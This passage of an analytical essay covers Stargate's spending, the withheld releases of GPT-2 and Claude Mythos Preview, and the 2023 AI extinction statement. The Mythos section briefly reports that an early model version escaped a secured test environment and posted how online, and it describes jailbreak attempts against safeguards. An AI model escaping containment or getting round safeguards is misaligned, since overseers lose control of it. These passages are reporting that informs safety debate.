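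OpenAI's post has the same emphasis. OpenAI first writes that the project will "secure American leadership in AI", create American jobs and bring economic benefit to the whole world. It then turns to reindustrialisation and the national security of the United States and its allies, and mentions the benefit of "all of humanity" near the end. In 2019 Altman had wanted AGI deployed "safely and securely", but the Stargate post does not mention safety.

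The speakers still described benefits to ordinary people. Ellison talked about better use of health records and personal cancer vaccines that robots could make in 48 hours. When Trump asked about medicine, Altman predicted that AI would help to cure diseases "at an unprecedented rate". But Trump said several times that he wanted the technology kept in the United States, and he named China as a competitor. None of the four men mentioned a danger from AI in their opening remarks.

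The circumstances of each announcement explain much of the change. In 2019 OpenAI needed capital, and Microsoft provided it. By 2025 it also needed land, power plants and permits, which governments help control, and a new president would naturally want to announce jobs. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's priorities had changed or only its audience.

Some of the work announced in 2025 was already under way. According to KSL's *Trump announces private-sector $500B investment in AI infrastructure*, it was not immediately clear whether the companies were updating an older plan. The Information had reported in March 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft were working on a $100 billion data-centre project, including a supercomputer called Stargate. Ellison said that ten buildings were going up in Abilene, Texas, where workers had begun clearing land by the end of May 2024. Son told Trump that the partners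 would not have decided to go ahead "unless you won". That may be true of the $500 billion, but work at Abilene began at least five months before the election.

### The objection that AGI is too vague to justify the spending

Son's prediction opens *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025), an essay by two prominent critics of the industry, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender. They argue that the term AGI has no precise meaning and that people define it in whatever way suits their finances or ideology, so its promoters can promise that it will do almost anything. They cite Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who expected AGI to solve climate change and so saw no need to worry about the emissions of data centres. In their account, such promises attract private capital and, "more alarmingly", public spending, while the people who make them avoid accountability. Hanna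 and Bender also say these promises helped to motivate Stargate and a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI that the House of Representatives had passed.

Their point about definitions is well supported. OpenAI alone had defined AGI by the Charter's test, by Brockman's mixture of Curie, Turing and Bach, and by the reported profit threshold. In a video about the 2019 deal, Altman gave Nadella another definition, systems that do "a lot of tasks at superhuman level". Hanna and Bender quote Son less carefully, omitting his "I think" and so turning his opinion into an assertion.

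The claim about public spending is weaker, at least for Stargate. The partners announced private money, and the essay gives no figure for public contributions. The public could still pay indirectly, for example if electricity companies charged all their customers for new power lines. Hanna and Bender could also reasonably add that emergency powers are a public resource.

A defender of Stargate could concede that AGI is a vague term and still justify the investment, because the investors are buying computing capacity, and its value depends on what people will pay to use it. Demand for it looks real. In September, Uko (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* that both companies were looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because their largest projects were not ready.

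The defender could also dispute the essay's description of ChatGPT as proficient only at predicting words from other words. That fairly describes much of a chatbot's training, but it does not obviously limit what the trained system can do. Astra's near-perfect score on research-level mathematics makes it hard to maintain that such programs have only one skill.

This reply makes a strong case for the value of the investment, but it does not address the complaint about accountability. When Microsoft's revenue depended on how AGI was defined, the company reportedly obtained a numerical threshold and later an outside panel. Son told the public that AGI was coming "very, very soon", which is too vague for anyone to show that he missed a deadline, although outsiders can check the promises about money, buildings and jobs.

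### What Stargate had built by late 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres through satellite images and official permits, counted seven Stargate sites in the United States in April 2026, of which only Abilene was running. According to its *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), the seven sites would have a combined capacity of more than 9 gigawatts (GW) by 2029, comparable to the peak electricity demand of New York City. The group first estimated that Abilene was using 0.6 GW, but a post by Oracle implied a much lower figure, and five days later the group cut its estimate to about 0.3 GW, according to its *Changelog*.

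Construction then sped up. On 10 September, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings, with 618 MW of power for computing equipment. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two will be working by 1 November, for a total of 824 MW and a capital cost of $31.2 billion. The date is based on how long the earlier buildings took, and Oracle had not given one. Including cooling and other needs, the six confirmed buildings use about 0.9 GW, roughly a tenth of what the partners plan for the seven sites.

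The $31.2 billion is about 6% of the promised $500 billion, and nearly half of the four years have passed. The figure excludes any spending by the partners at the other sites, and spending on a data centre rises late because the chips, which cost more than the building, are installed last. The partners could therefore still meet the target, but most of the work remains.

Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* attributes many of the project's problems to the decision to build power plants on site instead of waiting for a grid connection. Abilene's first two buildings were ready in 12 months, faster than any others Cleanview had measured, but equipment failures took the site offline for days at a time during its first winter. The next two buildings missed their March 2026 target. The developer put its costs, including the gas plants but not the chips,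 at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, compared with a typical $9 billion to $11 billion. Amazon, meanwhile, built a grid-powered data centre for Anthropic that passed 1 GW in March. Cleanview was promoting its own report on private power plants, but Epoch AI's timeline shows the same delay at Abilene.

Trump's promise of 100,000 jobs "almost immediately" is harder to check. Cleanview describes thousands of people working around the clock on the first Abilene buildings, but construction at the other six sites began in the second half of 2025 or later. So many jobs seem unlikely to have appeared that quickly, unless Trump was counting suppliers.

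The partners have not scaled back their overall plans, although OpenAI cancelled an expansion at Abilene and Microsoft took the space. In August, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) described a single campus larger than the seven earlier sites combined. Thomas (2026) reported in Cleanview's newsletter that a supplier received a permit in November for 620 gas engines at the Stargate campus in Shackelford County, near Abilene, where construction was well under way. According to Epoch AI projections in Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution*, that campus and another in New Mexico will be the two largest data centres in the world in 2030.

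Local opposition could still slow data-centre construction. In the November 2026 elections, the Democrats won both houses of Congress after backing curbs on construction, and voters approved dozens of local measures to limit it. Two days later, OpenAI published promises to the communities that host its data centres (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*). OpenAI repeated an earlier pledge to pay in full for the electricity and grid upgrades its sites require. It also promised to publish noise forecasts before building, to avoid most secrecy agreements with local officials, and to tell residents what jobs each site should bring.

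## Two models announced as too dangerous to release: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

AI companies have made news by describing a model and declining to release it. OpenAI did this in February 2019 with GPT-2, which could write passable prose. Anthropic did it in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark helped write OpenAI's announcement and later co-founded Anthropic.

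### What OpenAI held back in 2019

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) introduced GPT-2, a language model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. It could continue almost any opening for a page or more, but not reliably. About half of its attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit. It could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

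OpenAI feared that people would use models like GPT-2 to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. Its examples included misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam. It therefore withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, but published a technical paper and a smaller version with less than a tenth as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

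OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers had the skill to reproduce and publish the full model themselves. It hoped to limit how many organisations could do so at first, and to give the field time to discuss what such systems might do. It called the decision an experiment and wrote, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It compared its position with that of biotechnology and computer security, where researchers had long argued about what to publish. It also told readers excited about this kind of work that it was hiring.

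OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". The words "too dangerous" do not appear in the post, although people have attributed them to OpenAI ever since. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* puts "too dangerous to release" in quotation marks as the company's own declaration. The paraphrase is a fair description of the decision, since a company that withholds a model for fear of misuse presumably thinks it too dangerous to release at that moment, but it leaves out OpenAI's doubts about the decision.

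### The objections and the staged release

Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, saw little use in withholding work that was "very easily replicable", but thought the decision might set a precedent for later projects, according to The Decoder. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), posted on the fast.ai website a day after the announcement, presented the case for releasing the model on the grounds that this side had received little thoughtful input, but did not conclude that OpenAI should have released it.

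Others pointed out that the world had already coped with Photoshop. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake media had never been so easy to make, nor had people ever relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps: the small model in February, one with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Between steps, the company watched how people used the smaller versions and whether other laboratories were catching up. It also gave selected researchers early access to the larger ones.

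By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so Huyen was right that it was easy to copy. Yet none had published a full-sized version. The company Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had also chosen to release their models in stages. Any one of several groups could have ended the delay, but it lasted at least six months because they cooperated.

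The August post also contained the first real evidence about the danger. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, working with Cornell University, showed people news articles written by GPT-2, and 72% of one group found them credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the New York Times. A person had first picked out the better samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI thought a useful detector of such text would probably have to be right at least 99.9% of the time, but existing methods reached only the low to mid-90s. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of genuine posts would flag 50,000 in every million.

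These were experiments, and OpenAI did not describe any real disinformation campaign that had used GPT-2. According to The Decoder, the feared harms had still not occurred when the full model came out in November, and alternatives were available by then. This is limited evidence about the full model's risks, because the public had only had weaker versions until then.

OpenAI was right that machines would soon write convincing text cheaply and that detecting it would be difficult. It had much less reason to think that GPT-2 itself would do serious damage, and the Cornell results that would have supported its decision to withhold the model came six months later. Other companies settled on testing a model, adding safeguards and then selling access to it, rather than releasing it in stages. OpenAI did the same with GPT-3.

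### Anthropic's announcement of 7 April 2026

Anthropic had much more evidence when it withheld Mythos Preview seven years later. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

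Anthropic expected other developers, perhaps including less careful ones, to have similar models before long. It warned that the fallout "for economies, public safety, and national security" could be severe. It sought to give defenders a head start with its own model. OpenAI's founders had proposed a similar approach in 2015, which was to deal with a dangerous technology by building it first. Anthropic added that the United States and its allies had to keep "a decisive lead" in AI.

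Anthropic provided that head start through Project Glasswing. Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and five other partners would use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups working on the security of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Once the free credits ran out, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) they fed into the model, compared with the $10 Anthropic later charged for its successor.

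Anthropic withheld the model for a narrower reason than much of the coverage suggested. Its *System Card* (2026) attributes the decision "largely" to the model's cybersecurity skills and adds in a footnote that the company's safety policy had not required it. Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, "remain low". The Decoder reported that an early version had escaped from a secured test environment and posted details of how it did so online, but Anthropic considered such risks manageable. It mainly feared misuse by criminals and hostile states.

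Anthropic's launch post does not contain the words "too dangerous" either. The company wrote that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but that it wanted users to have models of the same class once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous outputs.

### Banks, officials and columnists

By mid-April, German banks were consulting the authorities and cybersecurity experts about the risks, and the Bank of England said testing of AI risks had intensified, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model*. Anthropic had already been discussing the model with American officials, and the British government's AI Security Institute had tested it.

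Some columnists were much more alarmed than the banks. Thomas Friedman of the New York Times called the decision a "terrifying warning sign" and wrote that superintelligent AI was arriving early, "at least in this area". That qualification matters because a model that excels at one kind of work is not superintelligent in the usual sense. Naughton (2026) described the model as a bombshell in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI heralds a new era of cybersecurity warfare*.

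Anthropic also received praise. Bloomberg's editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) approved of its "public-spirited process". Ingram's *Anthropic's new Mythos model* reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, also admired the move, and that he thought hostile developers would probably build a comparable model eventually. Willison, the programmer who tracked OpenAI's mission statements, wrote that calling a model too dangerous to release was a great way to build buzz, but that he expected the caution to be warranted this time.

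The experts Scientific American interviewed were calmer. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, called the announcement "a PR success, if nothing else" and said that many of his colleagues saw the model as more of the same. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought it was "a big deal" but unlikely to be the end of the world. Neither denied that the model was a significant advance.

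### The case that Mythos was nothing new

*Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, by the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport, made the most detailed sceptical argument. Newport pointed out that GPT-4 had exploited 87% of the known flaws in a 2024 test, and that Anthropic had credited its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, with finding more than 500 previously unknown ones. On a well-known cybersecurity test, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, which Newport considered solid but incremental progress. He also cited experiments in which small, cheap models found the same flaws Anthropic had advertised.

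He was right that the skill was not new. His point about the scores is weaker, because the same figures show that the failure rate fell by about half. In another test, on the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview produced 181. Newport noted that the Firefox attack required some common security features to be switched off. This makes the result a poor guide to real attacks, but it does not explain the gap between the two models.

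The experiments with small models show less than Newport suggested. A reader replied to his post by quoting the report from AISLE, the security company that ran them. AISLE had given the models the faulty code directly, often with hints, which makes a flaw much easier to find, and it called their performance an upper bound on what they would achieve alone.

In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, quoted a friend in cybersecurity who objected that outsiders could not evaluate Mythos and that Anthropic had not made clear what role people had played in the model's discoveries. Marcus also recommended a thread by Heidy Khlaaf, an expert on AI and cybersecurity, on why the model was probably less alarming than it sounded. But he credited Anthropic with "some admirable restraint"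 and argued that governments, rather than chief executives, should decide what companies may release.

### What outside tests found

The AI Security Institute could answer part of the complaint about access, because it had used the model itself. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

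The simulated network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. Martin compared the test to scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. Still, many real organisations have weak defences, and the institute concluded that the model could attack small, vulnerable ones once it had access to their networks.

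Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) separated two skills that the public debate had often treated as one. To measure skill at exploiting flaws, Epoch combined about 15 tests into one index. It found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead. Some sceptics had seen little difference between the two models, partly because they relied on results from an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on older tests.

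The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing had also paid for a great deal of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whom critics had accused of alarmism, was "50/50" on whether people had overstated the model's abilities, as he wrote in Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

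Anthropic's claim of a leap is therefore well supported for exploiting flaws, but less so for finding them. If attackers can turn a known flaw into a working attack more quickly, organisations have less time to install the fix.

### How many of the flaws were real

Anthropic's launch post gave a count of serious flaws but no false-positive rate (here, the share of reported flaws that turn out not to be real). Without that rate, readers could not tell how informative the count was. A tool that reports 10,000 flaws is a burden if 9,000 of them are not real, because somebody has to check them all.

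Anthropic published figures on 22 May in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). The model had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 6,202 flaws that it rated as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 (28%) of them. They found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were of high or critical severity. The unchecked reports could prove less accurate if the reviewers had started with the most convincing ones.

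The result was very different for curl, a widely used and heavily audited program. According to Epoch AI, the model found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. The two results are compatible, because when people and other programs have already removed most of the real flaws, a larger share of a new tool's reports will be mistaken.

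Anthropic's original claim of "thousands" of serious flaws looks sound, since even at the lower rate of 62.4%, the open-source scan alone would yield nearly 3,900. Repairing the flaws was much slower than finding them. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked it to slow down. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 7 June, maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596 disclosed flaws of all kinds.

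### Release after nine weeks

Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing on 2 June. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which it and, to its knowledge, every other developer had "yet to develop". A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards it described as "robust enough for a general release".

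Anthropic later said it had worked with governments and private testers in the weeks before the launch to attack Fable's safeguards, so some version of them must have existed when it wrote that nobody had developed any. The earlier statement may have meant only that they were unfinished, but readers could not have guessed that a release was days away.

The safeguards are separate AI systems that check for risky requests. They pass requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

 

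Penn, speaking for Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company knew it might block some harmless requests but wanted to make the model available safely as soon as it could.

In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus saw the release as proof of a trick. He wrote that Anthropic had "tacked some guardrails on" and played the media "like a fiddle". He noted that some of the same people had worked on the GPT-2 announcement, and summed up their method as "Scare, hype, release."

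He had the order of events right, but the order cannot show the company's motive, because a sincerely worried company would also warn people, build safeguards and then release the model. Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release models of this class later. It also kept Claude Mythos 5, the version without cybersecurity safeguards, for Glasswing's members, which Marcus overlooked when he claimed that anyone could now use Mythos "for the right price."

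A stronger objection is that the safeguards may not hold. The headline of Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is slightly misleading, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 still had the hacking skills, and only the safeguards kept customers from using them. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, participants in a bounty scheme found no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that gets past the safeguards across a wide range of requests. But the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

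On 12 June, three days after the launch, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company disabled both models for every customer in response. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards. It described the method as narrow and said that other public models could find the same minor flaws without it. Anthropic, which had warned in April that models like this could threaten national security, now argued that the government had overreacted.

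The Commerce Department soon lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). In October, Anthropic opened a larger program in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, and moved Glasswing's members into it.

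## The 2023 extinction statement and the charge that it distracts from present harms

On 30 May 2023, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement calling on the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside other large-scale dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Critics replied that such warnings distract from the harm AI already does.

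### Twenty-two words

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised the statement. It first approached a few prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely about AI's dangers. The text then reached the large AI companies, where some employees also signed, according to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). More than 350 people had signed by the time the Center published the statement.

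The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* page lists two more company heads as signatories, Mustafa Suleyman, then at Inflection AI, and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that nobody from Meta's leadership signed.

Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, kept the text short so that people who disagreed about the exact dangers and remedies could sign it. He told Roose that a "very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. He also called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. But Altman had already voiced his in public two weeks before the statement, when he told a Senate subcommittee that the technology could "go quite wrong".

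The New York Times put the story on its front page, according to *AISN #28* (2023), the Center for AI Safety's review of its own year. BBC News' *Newspaper headlines* recorded that The Times and the Daily Mail led with it in Britain, while several other papers focused on a row over Boris Johnson's WhatsApp messages. In Germany, DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement.

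Some coverage went further than the signatories had. They called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority alongside nuclear war, but they didn't compare the size of the two dangers or mention regulation. According to Guernsey Press (2023), The Times wrote that experts feared "as great a threat to humanity as nuclear war or pandemic" unless governments regulated AI. BBC News attributed warnings about weapons of mass destruction and "enfeebled" humans to the statement, though these presumably came from other material by the Center. But the Center had encouraged the comparison with nuclear war by placing the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War" in the headline of its press release.

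The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, responded quickly, saying his government was "looking very carefully at this". The president of the European Commission later quoted the whole statement in her annual State of the Union address. Both examples come from the Center for AI Safety, which had reason to show its influence.

### What the other texts of 2023 asked for

In Entman's terms, the statement has a problem and a judgement of its importance, but no cause or remedy. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, had proposed a specific remedy. It asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If they did not agree quickly, it asked governments to impose a moratorium. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety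 rules.

The letter also lists longer-term requests, including new regulators, tracking of large computing resources, watermarks for synthetic media and legal liability for harm. The pause would not have stopped other AI research or affected products already on the market, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), so it was narrower than its critics sometimes assumed. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, though few came from the leading AI companies. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks, and Elon Musk.

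The letter tried to use OpenAI's own words against it. The company had written that "at some point" it might be important for developers to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced ones to limit their growth. The letter responded, "We agree. That point is now."

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), published eight days before the extinction statement, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever called for coordination among the leading developers, more safety research and, eventually, an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. They suggested that developers could agree to limit how fast AI's abilities grew each year. But they thought stopping superintelligence altogether would be risky and difficult, because it would take "something like a global surveillance regime" and might still fail.

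They also wanted to exempt models below "a significant capability threshold" from licences and audits. They wrote that existing systems had risks "commensurate with other Internet technologies". They acknowledged that someone had to deal with those risks too, but they wanted the heaviest rules to apply to future systems rather than the products OpenAI was then selling.

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI itself warned in *Introducing Superalignment* that superintelligence could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction", and said that nobody knew how to control it. The company promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over four years, to a new team that would work out how to make such systems follow human intent. The post's most direct request was for engineers to apply for jobs. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

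A supporter of any of these plans could sign the Center's sentence. Bengio had called for a pause and Altman had just argued that stopping was impractical, yet both signed. Hendrycks wanted that breadth, but a government that accepted the statement would still not know whether to halt training, set up an inspection agency or pay for research.

### The distraction hypothesis

Critics charged the statement with distracting from present harms as soon as it was released, and the Times included the charge in its report on 31 May. The same month, the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* argued that a focus on "long-term imagined risks" does a disservice to the people and the planet that AI affects now.

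Hanna and Bender made the case at greater length in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The real harms they list include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that helps employers underpay their workers. They argue that companies' research reports "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios", and urge the public and regulators not to be taken in. Bender repeated the argument to the BBC in May 2026, saying that the companies were in effect telling people to "look over here" while they damaged the environment and exploited workers, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

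The journal Nature took the same side in a June 2023 editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It had two main complaints, according to the summary by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Talk of doomsday encourages nations to race one another, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. It also lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. (The complaint about investment is close to the argument that the warnings are a sales pitch.)

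The critics claim that readers might worry less about biased software after reading about extinction, and that lawmakers, regulators and funders might spend their limited time and money on the wrong problem. These claims need different evidence, because lawmakers could neglect present harms even if voters cared about them as much as ever. Hanna and Bender discuss both groups, but most of their complaint, like Nature's, is about institutions.

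Both claims also depend on how seriously to take the risk of extinction. Any time regulators spend on it is wasted if the risk is a fantasy, but if it is a serious possibility, moving some attention towards it could be the right decision, even if other work suffers. Hanna and Bender support their view partly by comparing language models to "enormous Magic 8 Balls" that cannot reason, but Astra's results in research mathematics have made that description outdated. The harms they list do not depend on the description, however, and a more capable system could make several of them worse.

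Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, argued that people can worry about two things at once, and that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. They wrote that *Nature* had no body of expertise that could justify dismissing the danger, given how many leading AI scientists took it seriously. Both men had a stake in the dispute. Matthew Connelly directed a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, and Huw Price, its former academic director, had signed the pause letter.

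The charge sometimes comes from within the industry. Swoboda and colleagues also cite Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, who said that current problems with AI deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. This suggests that talk of extinction did not serve every AI company, since Meta would otherwise have had no reason to discourage it.

### Three experiments on readers

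The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about AI's existential risks draws people's attention away from its present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses before each study, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards.

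The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

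Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing existential risks and immediate ones, how likely these were in the next ten years, and how large the impact would be. Not every study included every rating. The table shows how the ratings of people who read the existential headlines differed from the control group's. The p-value in brackets is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for testing many hypotheses at once. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

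| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28 (<0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 1–5 | +0.18 (<0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
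| Impact of immediate risks | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines raised concern about existential risk by about a quarter of a point on five-point scales. If they had also distracted people from immediate risks, concern about those risks should have fallen. In Study 1 it rose, perhaps because alarm about one danger spread to the other, but the evidence for a rise was weaker in Study 3.

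The exception is the fall in perceived impact in Study 2, which the distraction hypothesis predicts. The fall was clearly significant before the correction and narrowly missed the usual threshold afterwards. The correction is reasonable because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and three or four of them would probably have passed an uncorrected test by chance. Study 3 found no fall. A rough calculation from its published figures gives a plausible range of about −0.2 to +0.4 points, which allows for a small fall but not one as large as in Study 2. But Study 3 was not an exact repeat, because it had no British participants and asked each person to rate more statements.

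There is also some doubt about what the impact question measured. Participants rated existential risks, if they happened, as having about the same impact as immediate ones. Taken literally, this means they thought human extinction would be no worse than biased software, so many were probably answering a different question, such as how much the subject worried them.

In the discussion, Hoes and Gilardi write that existential narratives do "not reduce concern for immediate harms". In the results, they write more carefully that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which fits the figures better. Even so, participants in every group of Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so. The distraction hypothesis looks mostly wrong for readers of a few headlines.

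Years of such headlines might have a different effect, which a single session cannot detect. The control group also read nothing, so the comparison shows the effect of adding an extinction story to someone's reading. It doesn't test what happens when an extinction story replaces another story in a newspaper. Critics are at least as worried about that, because readers might never learn of wrongful arrests if an extinction story ran instead.

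The experiments also did not involve anyone acting as a legislator or funder, so the results leave open what happens to political agendas, research funding and the attention of regulators. For this reason, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) treats the distraction charge as still contested.

### Lawmakers and funders

Swoboda and colleagues try to settle the institutional claim by argument. They break it into four supposed effects of talk about existential risk: hype and investment grow, executives dominate policy debates, companies steer public discussion towards the future, and politicians write laws for future AI. For each, they ask whether the effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

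The paper finds a simpler explanation for most of this. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the worry. Executives already dominated policy debates in other industries, usually by playing down the dangers of their products, as tobacco companies did. The paper concludes that the charge is "largely unsupported", but concedes that some trade-offs are real. For example, money spent on cleaning up training data to reduce bias might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

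The paper shows more convincingly that the critics lack proof than that they are wrong. ChatGPT might explain the boom, but talk of extinction could still have contributed to it. Risto Uuk, a co-author, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.

Both sides cite California's AI legislation. In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which disputes a leading argument for existential risk, cites the bill as a sign of how influential the idea of existential risk has become. It also cites Sunak's 2023 summit on AI safety and the more than $600 million that the Future of Life Institute received. Swoboda and colleagues reply that the governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 and signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems.

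Both are right about what happened. Concern about extinction clearly reached the agenda, and the Center for AI Safety advised the British government on the scientific part of the summit. But to show distraction, critics would need evidence that work on present harms lost something as a result, such as a bill that legislators dropped or a grant that went elsewhere. California's record does not provide that evidence. The donor behind the $600 million might never have given it to research on bias.

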